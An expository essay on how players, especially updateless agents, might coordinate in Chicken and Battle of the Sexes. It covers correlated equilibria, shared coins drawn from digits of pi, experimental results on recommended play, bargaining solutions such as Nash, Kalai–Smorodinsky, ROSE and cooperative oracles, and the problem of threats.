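When each player rolls its own dice, the mixed equilibrium is the only one that treats the players alike. It gives each player an expected payoff of only 2 in Chicken and 2/3 in Battle of the Sexes, because independent rolls often lead to a crash or a mismatch.

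The equilibrium also gives neither player a reason to play it, since each is indifferent between its two actions. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, points out that players randomize in equilibrium only to keep others from deviating, and that randomizing doesn't benefit the player who does it. A small change in beliefs is also enough to break the indifference. If Row's prior gives Column a 0.49 probability of going Straight, Row expects a payoff of 2.04 from going Straight and 2.02 from Swerving, so it always goes Straight, and two agents who both estimate 0.49 always crash.

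In 1973, John Harsanyi showed how players could behave as the mixed equilibrium requires without rolling dice. Suppose each driver gets a small bonus or penalty for going Straight, depending on the driver's mood. The two are equally likely, and the other driver doesn't know which applies. If Column goes Straight half the time, Row strictly prefers Straight when it has a bonus and Swerving when it has a penalty. So Row also goes Straight half the time, and looks random to Column. Aumann treats the probability of 1/2 as a description of what each player believes about the other, who may have no doubt about what to do. Both accounts make the mixed equilibrium easier to understand, but they don't explain why players would reach it. Even with small private bonuses and penalties, Chicken has equilibria in which one player always goes Straight and the other always Swerves.

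Private dice also have to stay private, but if Row is a program, its "dice" may be a calculation that Column can repeat. If Column predicts every roll and responds to it, the players never crash, and each averages 2.5. But Row then has no reason to keep rolling, since always going Straight is worth 4 against such an opponent. If both players predict each other's rolls, and each responds as if the other's roll were final, they both Swerve when both roll Straight, and crash when both roll Swerve. Each then averages 2 again. Exact copies that generate their random numbers from the same input always get the same roll and take the same action, so in ordinary Chicken they should just Swerve.

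Players who can communicate can coordinate better with their private dice. In distributed computing, identical processors can choose a leader by each drawing a random number and exchanging the results. Two drivers could do the same, so that both see both numbers, and let the one with the higher number go Straight. If the numbers have n binary digits, they tie with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a few dozen digits make a tie very unlikely. The method is fair only if neither driver can see the other's number before choosing its own.

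### A shared coin

A shared coin is a random or unpredictable result that both players can see and use to decide who gets the preferred outcome. In Chicken, Row might go Straight on heads and Column on tails. In Battle of the Sexes, they might both play A on heads and B on tails. As in the commit-or-wait game, the coin gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5 in Chicken and 1.5 in Battle of the Sexes, more than the mixed equilibrium gives in either game.

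Nobody has to enforce the result, because each player does best to obey the coin if the other does. When Row wins the toss in Chicken and goes Straight, Column gets 1 by Swerving and 0 by going Straight. When Column Swerves, Row gets 4 by going Straight and 3 by Swerving. Traffic lights work the same way, and a commenter on LessWrong suggested that divination, such as reading entrails, may once have had a similar use.

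### Correlated equilibrium

A shared coin is one example of a correlated equilibrium, which is a rule for drawing a joint outcome at random and telling each player their part. Each player does best by obeying if the other obeys. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, some correlated equilibria do better than the coin because each player learns less about the other's move.

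To find the best rule that treats the players alike, let x be the probability that it tells both to Swerve, y the probability that it sends only Row Straight, which equals the probability that it sends only Column Straight, and z the probability that it sends both Straight. Then x + 2y + z = 1.

- A player who hears "Swerve" compares 3x + y from obeying with 4x from going Straight, and obeys if y is at least x.
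- A player who hears "Straight" compares 4y from obeying with 3y + z from Swerving, and obeys if y is at least z.

(Strictly, each of these payoffs should be divided by the probability of hearing that instruction, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

If both obey, each player averages 3x + 5y. Each player gets 3 when both swerve, an average of 2.5 over the two unequal outcomes, and nothing in a crash. The best rule therefore never tells both to go Straight, and it tells both to Swerve as often as the first condition allows. This gives x = y = 1/3 and an average payoff of 8/3 each, or about 2.67.

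The first condition only just holds. A player who hears "Swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so it expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2 from obeying and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 from going Straight. A player who hears "Straight" knows the other heard "Swerve", so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. Aumann uses the same rule for a version of Chicken that pays 6 each if both players swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. In this version, a player who hears "Swerve" strictly prefers to obey.

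A referee could carry out this rule by drawing one of three cards, marked "Row", "Column" and "Neither", and telling each player only whether their own card came up. A player goes Straight if their card came up and Swerves otherwise. The draw must stay secret because if both players saw the "Neither" card, each would expect the other to Swerve and would go Straight. With a coin that both can see, the most they can each average is 2.5.

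The extra secrecy helps only when mutual swerving is worth more to each player than the average of the two unequal outcomes. If mutual swerving gave each player 2 instead of 3, the ordinary coin would be best. With the harsher payoffs in Schwarz's textbook, the coin gives each player 0 on average, and no correlated equilibrium gives both of them more. In Battle of the Sexes, the coin already gives the highest combined payoff in the table.

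Correlated equilibria can also be worse for both players than the mixed equilibrium. In Chicken, a rule that puts probability 1/3 on the crash and on each of the two unequal outcomes satisfies both conditions, but gives each player an average of only 5/3. Correlated equilibria that treat the players alike give average payoffs from 5/3 to 8/3, and many others favour one player. Allowing correlated play therefore gives the players more equilibria to choose between.

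### Aumann's argument from rationality

Aumann argues that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium even without a referee. In his model, a state of the world is a complete description that includes what each player does. Each player has a prior over these states, learns something about the actual one and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that information. Aumann proves that if the players share a prior and all do this in every state, their actions form a correlated equilibrium.

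The theorem holds because whenever Row goes Straight, Straight is the best action given Row's information, so it is at least as good as Swerving on average over those situations. This is the obedience condition, with Row's own reasoning in place of the referee's instruction. Demski raised this theorem in the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* as a sense in which game theory can follow from individual rationality.

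The theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the players will reach. It also may not apply to updateless agents who treat their choices as linked, because Aumann holds the others' actions fixed when he asks whether a player could have done better. Two exact copies that always Swerve in Chicken put all the probability on mutual swerving, which violates the first condition, although each may have good reason to swerve.

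The common prior assumption is a further difficulty. Aumann defends it by saying that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Two updateless agents that reason from an early enough prior have received no information, so on this view their priors should match, but Demski doubts this.

Without the assumption, the theorem rules out very little. Aumann notes that in games like Chicken, where neither action is clearly inferior, each player can then expect nearly the highest payoff in the table. Both drivers may be almost certain that the other will Swerve, expect a payoff of almost 4, and then crash. He also gives an example in which each player's loss is the other's gain, yet both expect to win 3.

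*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) calls the common prior assumption controversial. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) supports Aumann's conclusion with a weaker version of the assumption. It starts from the principle that rational people do not accept bets that guarantee someone else a profit, and extends it to all the players jointly. The economist Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that a theory should explain how the players came to share a prior, perhaps through an earlier stage of the game. Learning might sometimes be enough to produce a correlated equilibrium. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes an admittedly contrived case in which agents that learn by logical induction converge to one in Chicken.

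### Recommended play in the laboratory

An experimenter can supply the common prior by telling everyone the distribution from which recommendations are drawn. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, did this with 192 people, mostly undergraduates, in 16 sessions of 12. Their version of Chicken paid 7 each if both players Swerved and nothing if both went Straight. If only one went Straight, that player got 9 and the other got 3. Everyone played 40 rounds against changing opponents. In 20 of the rounds, the computer drew an outcome from the announced distribution and privately recommended an action to each player, who had been told that following it was optional.

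Each session used one of four distributions. The table compares how often people followed the recommendations with how often their choices would have matched the recommendations if they had ignored them and played the mixed equilibrium.

| Recommended outcomes | Correlated equilibrium? | Payoff if all obey | Followed | Followed by chance | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good": a third each on both Swerve and the two unequal outcomes | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
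| "Nash": half each on the two unequal outcomes | Yes | 6 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| "Bad": 40% on each unequal outcome, 20% on a crash | Yes | 4.8 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| "Very good": 80% on both Swerve, 10% on each unequal outcome | No | 6.8 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

Without recommendations, people's payoffs averaged 5.39, almost exactly the 5.4 of the mixed equilibrium. The good and Nash recommendations changed behaviour most, and people tended to do better the more often they followed them. The Nash recommendations, which work like a shared coin, reduced crashes from 16% of games to 11%. But the differences in average payoff between the four kinds of recommendation were not statistically significant.

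People did not simply obey the experimenter. The "very good" recommendations would have paid the most if everyone had followed them, but a player told to Swerve could gain by going Straight, and overall people played much as they did without recommendations. They also largely ignored the bad recommendations, even though following them was a correlated equilibrium. They seem to have wanted recommendations that were both safe to follow and better than what they could expect without them.

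Under the Nash recommendations, people told to Swerve did so 78% of the time, while people told to go Straight did so only 57% of the time. In the mixed equilibrium, these figures would be 60% and 40%, so the recommendations raised both by a similar amount. Still, the main obstacle was that players who won the toss often Swerved anyway, perhaps because they weren't sure that the other player would.

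An earlier experiment also suggests that doubts about the other player matter. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2006) found that people playing a version of Chicken were reluctant to follow some recommendations. According to Duffy and Feltovich, participants followed about 80% of the recommendations in the basic version, and usually more when they played against a computer program that always followed its own.

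### Coins made from mathematics

Two agents that cannot communicate and have no shared physical coin can still calculate the same digits of pi. For example, they could convert the description of their game into a number n and use the nth decimal digit. If it is even, Row goes Straight, and if it is odd, Column does. The digit only needs to be uncertain under the probabilities the agents use to choose their policies, even though it isn't random. If both agents assign probability 1/2 to even and to odd, the rule is worth 2.5 to each, like an ordinary coin. Because anyone can calculate the digit, it cannot replace the referee who keeps part of the result secret.

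Kosoy claims that agents effectively always have a shared coin. In a repeated game, they can use the parity of time, so that Row goes Straight in even rounds and Column in odd ones. In a game played once, they can use the parity of logical time, which Kosoy says one can define precisely for agents that reason about their own reasoning. Kosoy doesn't give the details, but elsewhere in the same discussion compares logical time to the strength of the proof system an agent has reached in its search for an outcome it can guarantee. The "coin" might then be whether the agents settle on an outcome at an odd or even stage of this search.

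An agent partly controls the stages of its reasoning, unlike the rounds of a repeated game. If it can add or skip one stage, it can change the result. Two agents that count their stages differently may also read the same coin in opposite ways. *Logical Time* describes agents that predict each other as competing to be later in logical time, although in games like Chicken an agent in a sense wants to be earlier. Parity works as a fair coin only if neither agent tries to influence when they settle.

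### Choosing the digit and its meaning

A shared coin can't by itself make two identical agents act differently, since both see the same result and respond in the same way. They also need labels, such as "Row" and "Column", and a convention for which player goes Straight on "even". If each instead adopts "I go Straight if the digit is even", they crash on even digits and both Swerve on odd ones, for an average of 1.5 each. In Battle of the Sexes, if each adopts "my favourite if the digit is even", they never match.

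Even so, the coin makes the problem easier. Before anyone knows the digit, Row and Column have no reason to disagree about the convention, since in Chicken "even means Row" and "even means Column" are both worth 2.5 to each of them. They only need to choose the same one. But an updateless agent's prior gives it no reason to prefer either, and if both choose at random, the coin doesn't help. They adopt the same convention half the time, so each averages (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2 in Chicken, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, each averages (1.5 + 0)/2 = 3/4, which they could get without a coin by each choosing their own favourite half the time.

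They also have to choose the same digit. The first decimal digit of pi is 1 and the second is 4, so if an even digit favors Row, Row would prefer the second and Column the first. Using the game's description to pick the digit doesn't completely solve this, because there are many ways to turn a description into a number, and an agent could look for one that gives a digit it likes. In a LessWrong discussion of Chicken, someone asked how agents who can't communicate would know which digit to use, or how many digits the other already knew. Someone replied that they might find a digit that stood out, as strangers might find a place to meet in New York, but wasn't sure this would work in practice.

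Obscure digits may also become known. People on LessWrong used the trillionth digit of pi as an example of an unknown fact so often that one commenter looked it up and reported that it was 2.

An agent that can calculate further than its opponent has an advantage. If Column chooses which digit to use and already knows the candidates' values, it can pick one that makes it win and get 4, while Row, who still thinks the coin is fair, agrees to Swerve and gets 1. Being updateless does not make an agent ignore an answer that its prior already includes. Updateless choice prevents this exploitation only if both agents are uncertain about the digit under their priors and neither prior influenced which digit was chosen.

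### Why the loser should comply

A player who loses the toss in Chicken will Swerve if it is sure that the winner will go Straight. The difficulty arises when the loser can hope to have the result set aside. Suppose each player honours the coin only if it predicts that the other would honour it after losing, and that they otherwise play the mixed equilibrium. An updateful loser would get 1 from honouring the coin and 2 from the mixed equilibrium, so it refuses. The other player predicts this, so they never use the coin, and each averages 2. An updateless agent evaluates both policies by its prior, under which honouring the coin whether it wins or loses is worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.5. This is more than 2, so it honours the coin even after losing.

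In Battle of the Sexes, even an updateful loser would honour the coin under this rule, because losing is worth 1 and the mixed equilibrium is worth only 2/3. But if a refusal led to a new toss, the loser would refuse, because a new toss is worth 1.5. An updateless agent would foresee that if both players asked for another digit whenever they lost, they would never settle anything.

With a digit of pi, the loser has to honour a result it has calculated, as in the version of counterfactual mugging in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a variant by Wei Dai in which the agent has to choose its decision rule before it can calculate the digit, but can calculate it once Omega makes the offer. If the agent gives even and odd equal probability when it chooses, it probably wants a rule that pays even after it has proved that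 it lost. An agent that is updateless about observations but updates on its calculations would therefore honour a physical coin but might refuse to honour the digit.

People disagree about whether complying in the mathematical case is rational. A commenter on Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argued that mathematical uncertainty is different because only one answer was ever possible. The loser of a physical coin flip can think of its sacrifice as benefiting a version of itself for whom the coin landed the other way, but when the outcome depends on pi, that version could never have existed.

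Dai discussed a case with much higher stakes, in which a digit of pi decides which of two machines with different goals controls the universe. The winner can keep control, which is worth 10¹⁰ to it, or hand control to the loser, which is worth 10²⁰ to the loser. Before either knows the digit, both would prefer a rule that the winner always hands over control. Another commenter first argued that both machines can calculate the digit, so the winner should use that knowledge and keep everything. The commenter changed position more than once, and in the end neither the commenter nor Dai was sure what the right decision was. A third participant argued for handing over control because about half of all such digits come out each way, so a policy of complying does well across many cases. The objection was that this changes the problem, because the agent is then coordinating with players in other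 cases as well as with its opponent in this one.

The argument for complying is strongest when the other player's conduct depends on what the agent would do after losing, but it doesn't rule out trying to bully the winner. Suppose Row goes Straight even when it loses, and thinks that Column will give way with probability c after winning and will honour the coin whenever Row wins. Before the toss, this policy is worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 4c = 2 + 2c, which is more than the 2.5 from complying if c is above 1/4. The threshold is the same after losing, when Row compares 4c with 1, so updateless choice makes no difference. Two agents who each think the other will give way will crash whatever the digit is.

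## Choosing an equilibrium by a bargaining solution

Two players in the same position have an obvious reason to use a fair coin. If one has more to gain, the right odds for the coin are less clear. One proposal is for each player to work out what the two would have agreed on if they could have negotiated, and then play its part in that agreement. If both calculate this the same way, they reach the same equilibrium without communicating.

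### Acting on an imagined agreement

Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose this as a theory of how people make decisions that depend on one another. They tested it on a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma that they call the Boobytrap game. People's choices fitted the theory well but did not match the standard predictions based on Nash equilibrium.

In Radzvilas's (2016) *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, a player first lists the agreements that neither side would want to break. Without outside enforcement, these are the correlated equilibria. The player then uses a formula from bargaining theory to choose one of them, and carries out its own part. In Battle of the Sexes, the list includes every agreement to choose between the two matches by tossing a coin, whatever the coin's odds. In Chicken, the list excludes an agreement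 that both players always Swerve.

An imagined agreement doesn't bind anyone, however. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018) cites Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and sees no rational grounds for expecting the other player to do their part. This seems right, but a player in Battle of the Sexes doesn't need to be bound, because expecting the other to play their part is reason enough to do the same. It is harder to explain where that expectation comes from, and Radzvilas's thesis, *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016), concludes that hypothetical bargaining gives no definitive answer to how people coordinate. For two updateless agents, the expectation would have to come from their priors.

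### Four answers to an unequal game

A bargaining solution is a formula that picks one outcome from those that are jointly possible, given what happens without agreement. The payoffs the players receive if they reach no agreement are the disagreement point. In a symmetric game with a symmetric disagreement point, the usual solutions add little to the idea of a fair coin. They come apart in this unequal Battle of the Sexes:

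| Unequal Battle of the Sexes | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If a shared coin picks A with probability w, Row expects 4w + (1 − w) = 1 + 3w and Column expects w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w. Suppose for now that the players always mismatch if they don't agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

- The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is (1 + 3w)(2 − w) = 2 + 5w − 3w², which is highest at w = 5/6.
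- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain. Row could gain at most 4 and Column at most 2, so (1 + 3w)/4 = (2 − w)/2, and w = 3/5.
- The egalitarian solution gives both players the same gain and makes it as large as possible. This requires 1 + 3w = 2 − w, so w = 1/4.
- The utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of the payoffs. The sum is 3 + 2w, so w = 1.

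| Solution | Probability of A | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5/6 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3/5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Egalitarian | 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 1 |

These answers cover most of the range between the two matches, so the players may disagree about which formula to use almost as much as they disagreed about which equilibrium to play.

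### The axioms that separate them

Economists usually defend a bargaining solution by listing properties, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should have, and then proving that only one formula has them all. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share three of these properties. They never pick an outcome when another available one would be better for both players, they treat players in identical positions alike, and they give the same answer whatever scale each player uses to measure its utility. Choosing between the two solutions requires a fourth axiom.

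The Nash solution's fourth axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing outcomes the players would not have chosen does not change the solution. If the players can no longer use any coin that picks A less than half the time, the Nash solution is still w = 5/6. But the most Column could gain falls from 2 to 1.5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from 3/5 to 13/17, and Column's payoff drops from 1.4 to 1.24.

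Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses bargaining theory to study how agents in distant parts of the universe might compromise without contact, and finds this axiom appealing. An argument against it is that Column could have used the lost coins as bargaining chips, offering to drop its most one-sided demands if Row dropped its own, so it makes some sense that losing them weakens Column.

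The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead satisfies individual monotonicity, which says that a player should not end up with less when the set of possible outcomes grows and the best the other player could hope for stays the same. Kalai and Kalai (2011) mention that Kalai and Smorodinsky criticized the Nash solution in 1975 for lacking monotonicity. For example, suppose the players can match on three options, which pay 4 and 0, 0 and 4, and 3 and 3. The Nash solution is the third, whose payoffs have a product of 9. If Column's payoff from the first option rises from 0 to 2.8, that option's product becomes 11.2. The Nash solution then switches to it, and Column gets 2.8 instead of 3, even though the only change was an increase in one of Column's payoffs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give both players about 3.08 after this change.

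The egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger condition, that neither player should lose when the set of possible outcomes grows. In the standard Battle of the Sexes, each player gets 1.5 under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. Raising Row's payoff from 2 to 4 in outcome A, which produces the unequal game, lowers Column's payoff to 1.17 under the Nash solution and 1.4 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, but raises it to 1.75 under the egalitarian solution. The utilitarian solution ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave a player with less than they would have had without an agreement.

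Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to Kalai–Smorodinsky, partly because the Nash solution also emerges from models of actual bargaining. In the best-known model, the players take turns making offers, and talks may break down after each refusal. As the chance of breakdown shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. Treutlein also thinks separate reasoners are more likely to discover a simple formula with plausible axioms, which would make the Nash solution a possible focal point.

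The Nash solution is guaranteed to be unique only if the players can randomize jointly. Radzvilas describes a game whose players can match on outcomes worth 17 and 2, 2 and 17, or 5 and 5, with a disagreement point of (1, 1). The product of the gains is 16 for all three, so they tie, although the equal outcome seems the natural agreement. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the two unequal outcomes would break the tie, since each player's expected payoff would be 9.5 and the product of the gains would be 72.25. Without a coin, the two matching outcomes in the standard Battle of the Sexes also tie.

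Radzvilas instead counts the outcomes each player would have preferred to the one they agree on, and looks for an agreement that makes these numbers equal. If the players can match on outcomes worth 6 and 3, 3 and 6, or 5 and 5, this method selects the last, because each player gives up one better outcome. If only two matches are available, one player gives up a better outcome and the other gives up nothing, so neither match makes the numbers equal.

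### Why utility scales matter

Suppose we multiply Column's payoffs by 3, which leaves its preferences unchanged. A is then worth 4 and 3, and B is worth 1 and 6. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't change. The egalitarian solution now requires 1 + 3w = 6 − 3w, so w rises from 1/4 to 5/6. The payoffs sum to 7 for every coin, so every coin is now a utilitarian solution. If we multiply by 4 instead, the utilitarian solution is always B, whereas with the original payoffs it was always A.

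The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions therefore require a way to compare one player's utility with another's, which the payoffs in a game don't normally provide. If Column's payoffs are tripled, the Nash solution gives each player 3.5, and no other outcome has a higher total. So there is one scale on which the Nash solution is both egalitarian and utilitarian, and the Nash formula in effect determines that scale without a separate comparison of the players' utilities.

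One could put the players' utilities on a common scale, for example by giving them the same variance across the possible outcomes, and then maximize their sum. Treutlein gives a counterexample with four outcomes, whose payoffs are (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). The two players' payoffs already have the same variance. The third outcome has the highest sum, but it gives the first player −1. Both players could have had 0 by pursuing their own interests, so a first player who foresees this outcome has no reason to take part.

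Maximizing the sum of utilities also fits poorly with how people behave when one of them has much more power. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (2022) gives the example of a gangster and a frightened sidekick. If the sidekick hands over a stolen watch, the gangster keeps it, and if the gangster hands it over, the sidekick looks at it and gives it back. The watch might do more good in the hands of the poorer sidekick, but both know they wouldn't agree to that.

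### Choosing the disagreement point

The players wouldn't necessarily mismatch every time if they failed to agree. They might fall back on the mixed equilibrium, in which Row plays A with probability 2/3 and Column plays A with probability 1/5. Row then gets 4/5 on average and Column gets 2/3. Measured from this point, the product of the gains is

(1 + 3w − 4/5)(2 − w − 2/3) = (1/5 + 3w)(4/3 − w),

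which is highest at w = 19/30. The table gives the new results for all four solutions.

| Solution | Probability of A from (0, 0) | Probability of A from (4/5, 2/3) | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5/6 | 19/30 | 2.9, 1.37 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3/5 | 5/9 | 2.67, 1.44 |
| Egalitarian | 1/4 | 17/60 | 1.85, 1.72 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 4, 1 |

Under the Nash solution, moving the disagreement point from the mismatch to the mixed equilibrium lowers Row's payoff by 0.6 and raises Column's by 0.2. Row would therefore prefer to measure gains from the mismatch, and Column from the mixed equilibrium.

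Radzvilas considers this a serious problem for the whole approach. Any equilibrium of the game could serve as the disagreement point, so choosing one is itself an equilibrium selection problem. If the players take matching on A as the disagreement point, no agreement is better for both, so they stay with A, and the same holds for B. Players who start from different disagreement points may also make incompatible choices. If Row starts from A and Column from B, Row plays A, Column plays B, and both get 0.

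Treutlein also points out that agents that never communicate have no talks that could break down, so it isn't clear what "no agreement" would mean for them. For agents that treat their choices as evidence about each other's, Treutlein shows that any outcome better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium can be stable. These outcomes include the Nash bargaining solution with a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point and, in Chicken, mutual swerving, which both players prefer to the mixed equilibrium. But so many outcomes can be stable that stability doesn't determine which one the agents should choose.

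### Threats

The disagreement point becomes even more contentious if the players can choose it. Let r and c be the disagreement payoffs of Row and Column. In the unequal game, moving the coin's odds always costs one player three times as much as the other gains, or a third as much, and at the Nash solution Row's gain is three times Column's. Row's payoff is then

(7 + r − 3c)/2,

provided that this lies between 1 and 4. Row wants r − 3c to be as high as possible, and Column wants it to be as low as possible.

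In 1953, Nash analysed bargaining in which each player first chooses what to do if the talks fail. In this game, Row threatens to play A and Column threatens to play B, which makes r − 3c zero. If Row switched its threat to B, r − 3c would fall to −5, and if Column switched to A, it would rise to 1, so neither wants to change. The threat point is therefore (0, 0) again, and Column gets 1.17 instead of the 1.37 it would get from bargaining that starts at the mixed equilibrium. Treutlein shows that in some games, bargaining from such a threat point can leave a player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium.

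The incentive extends to outcomes outside the table. If Row could commit to harming Column whenever they failed to agree, and so lower c to −1/3 without reducing its own disagreement payoff, it would get the full 4. Even a threat that would lower both players' disagreement payoffs by 0.2 raises Row's payoff from 3.5 to 3.7. Both players thus have a reason to threaten outcomes that neither wants. An updateless agent can make such threats credible by sticking to its policy, but another updateless agent may refuse to give in for the same reason, and then the threatened outcome happens.

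*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) discusses this problem for games in which the players can pay each other. Under one formula for such games, the CoCo value (short for cooperation and competition), the players choose the outcome with the most money in total. They then decide who pays whom by imagining a contest in which each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. If the payoffs in the unequal game are dollars, the players match on A, for a total of $5. In the imagined contest each insists on its favourite and gets nothing, so they split the $5 equally and Row pays Column $1.50. Suppose Row also has a button that costs Column $1 and does nothing for Row. Row would press it in the contest, so Row now gets $3 and Column gets $2. Being able to hurt Column earns Row an extra 50 cents, and a more harmful button would earn it more.

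Diffractor traces the fault to the CoCo value's axiom that having more options never harms a player. Chicken is a counterexample, because a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well against any sensible opponent, who Swerves. If the driver gains the ability to Swerve, the opponent will start asking them to do so. The CoCo value in effect rewards a player who could have acted less harmfully as if they had been stuck with their most harmful action.

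Diffractor first suggested using a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point, so that each player's fallback is a best response to the other's rather than something chosen to hurt them. This removes many threats, but there are many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor saw no principled way to choose one. A commenter also doubted that updateless agents would accept the restriction, since such an agent can choose any policy, and its best one may well be to go Straight if bargaining breaks down. The commenter suggested that the disagreement point should be whatever actually happens when bargaining fails, but noted that nobody can observe this if the players always agree.

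### The ROSE value

Diffractor then proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, which averages the players' payoffs across two imagined games, one in which Row moves first and one in which Column does. The first player chooses an action, knowing that the second will respond in its own interest, and can pay the second to respond differently. The second player then offers to switch to the outcome with the highest total payoff, guaranteeing the first player what it would otherwise have got and keeping the rest.

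In the unequal game with payoffs in dollars, if Row goes first, it plays A, Column matches, and they get $4 and $1. If Column goes first, it plays B and would get $2. Row then offers that they both play A instead, pays Column $2 of the $5 total and keeps $3. On average, Row gets $3.50 and Column gets $1.50. Row's button no longer makes any difference, because pressing it would lower the total and Column's fallback by the same amount, so Row could not get any more from Column.

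Without money, we look for an exchange rate between the players' utilities at which the same procedure needs no payments. Here, one unit of Column's utility counts as three of Row's, so A is worth 4 to Row and 3 to Column, B is worth 1 to Row and 6 to Column, and both total 7. Each player gets their favourite match when they go first. Averaging over who goes first gives Row 2.5 and Column 4.5, or 1.5 in Column's original units, the same as a fair coin flip between A and B. The result is the same whether the disagreement point is (0, 0) or the mixed equilibrium. On this approach, the disagreement point only limits how much a player can demand before the other would rather walk away. Once that limit no longer constrains a player's demand, they gain nothing by making the disagreement point worse for the other player.

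Some threats still work under the ROSE value. Row may be able to harm Column only if Column responds in ways Row dislikes. This can lower Column's fallback without lowering the best total, so Row can extract more. The benefit of such a threat is proportional to what the threatener gains from compliance, not to the harm threatened, so the ROSE value is still an improvement on the CoCo value. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE outcomes, so the players may again have to choose between them.

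The main difficulty for updateless agents is perhaps the imagined order of moves. The ROSE value assumes that each player goes first half the time and otherwise responds in its own interest to the other player's move. Two updateless agents in Chicken may each insist on going first every time. The ROSE value describes a reasonable settlement of that dispute, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to accept the settlement if the agent's prior favours holding out.

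### Cooperative oracles

Cooperative oracles select a good equilibrium through the agents' beliefs. Fallenstein and colleagues defined reflective oracles, and the same agents can reach different equilibria depending on which one they use. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017) proposes choosing one that is roughly Pareto-optimal for the agents involved. The agents still follow their own programs and the oracle still gives them accurate predictions, so the choice only matters where more than one set of predictions would be accurate.

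Garrabrant's Pareto standard counts only the programs on which a game's outcome depends. An ordinary Pareto standard would count every possible program, because the oracle serves them all. For every program with a goal, another has the opposite goal, so any change would make some program worse off, and every outcome would count as Pareto-optimal. Under Garrabrant's standard, a bystander's preference that two drivers crash doesn't count if neither driver's program refers to the bystander.

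A later post in *Cooperative Oracles* applies this to bargaining. Each player specifies the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. It must have at least one acceptable response to anything the others might do, and its acceptable responses must not change abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Garrabrant proves that the players' sets of acceptable outcomes then always overlap, and the procedure picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from the overlap. Suppose each driver in Chicken considers itself exploited if it goes Straight less often than the other. Both then accept only the outcomes in which they go Straight equally often. The best of these is for neither to go Straight, which gives each driver 3. Neither driver is simply maximizing its own payoff, so the result needn't be a Nash equilibrium.

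In Battle of the Sexes, if each player is willing to go wherever the other is more likely to go, matching on A and matching on B are both acceptable and Pareto-optimal. The cooperative oracle then chooses arbitrarily which player gets their preferred outcome. The players will still match, because they rely on the same oracle. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle produces, so the idea doesn't depend entirely on a hypothetical oracle. But two agents that ran different procedures, or broke ties differently, could mismatch.

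This strengthens Slepnev's objection, in the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, that the oracle needs a will of its own and is therefore another solution imposed from above. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Slepnev had in mind, both players would welcome an oracle that led them towards mutual cooperation. In the unequal Battle of the Sexes, outcome A gives Row 4 and Column 1, while B gives Row 1 and Column 2. The oracle therefore has to favour one player, and each player, if able to choose the oracle, would choose one that favoured it.

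Garrabrant sees the main benefit as turning a group problem into an individual one. Each player only has to specify what it considers fair to itself, and the oracle chooses the equilibrium. Garrabrant described the question of how a player should define what is fair to itself as "still wide open".

### When agents enforce different solutions

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two well-meaning agents who go to war because they answer that question differently. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other regards any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as bullying.

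Suppose that in the unequal game Row enforces the Nash solution and Column enforces the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both measured from (0, 0). Row demands 3.5 and Column demands 1.4. Row gets 3.5 only if the coin picks A at least 5/6 of the time, which leaves Column at most 1.17. Column gets 1.4 only if the coin picks A at most 3/5 of the time, which leaves Row at most 2.8. The two demands are therefore incompatible, even though neither agent demands everything and each can defend its demand with a set of reasonable axioms. If both refuse to match until the other gives way, they both get 0.

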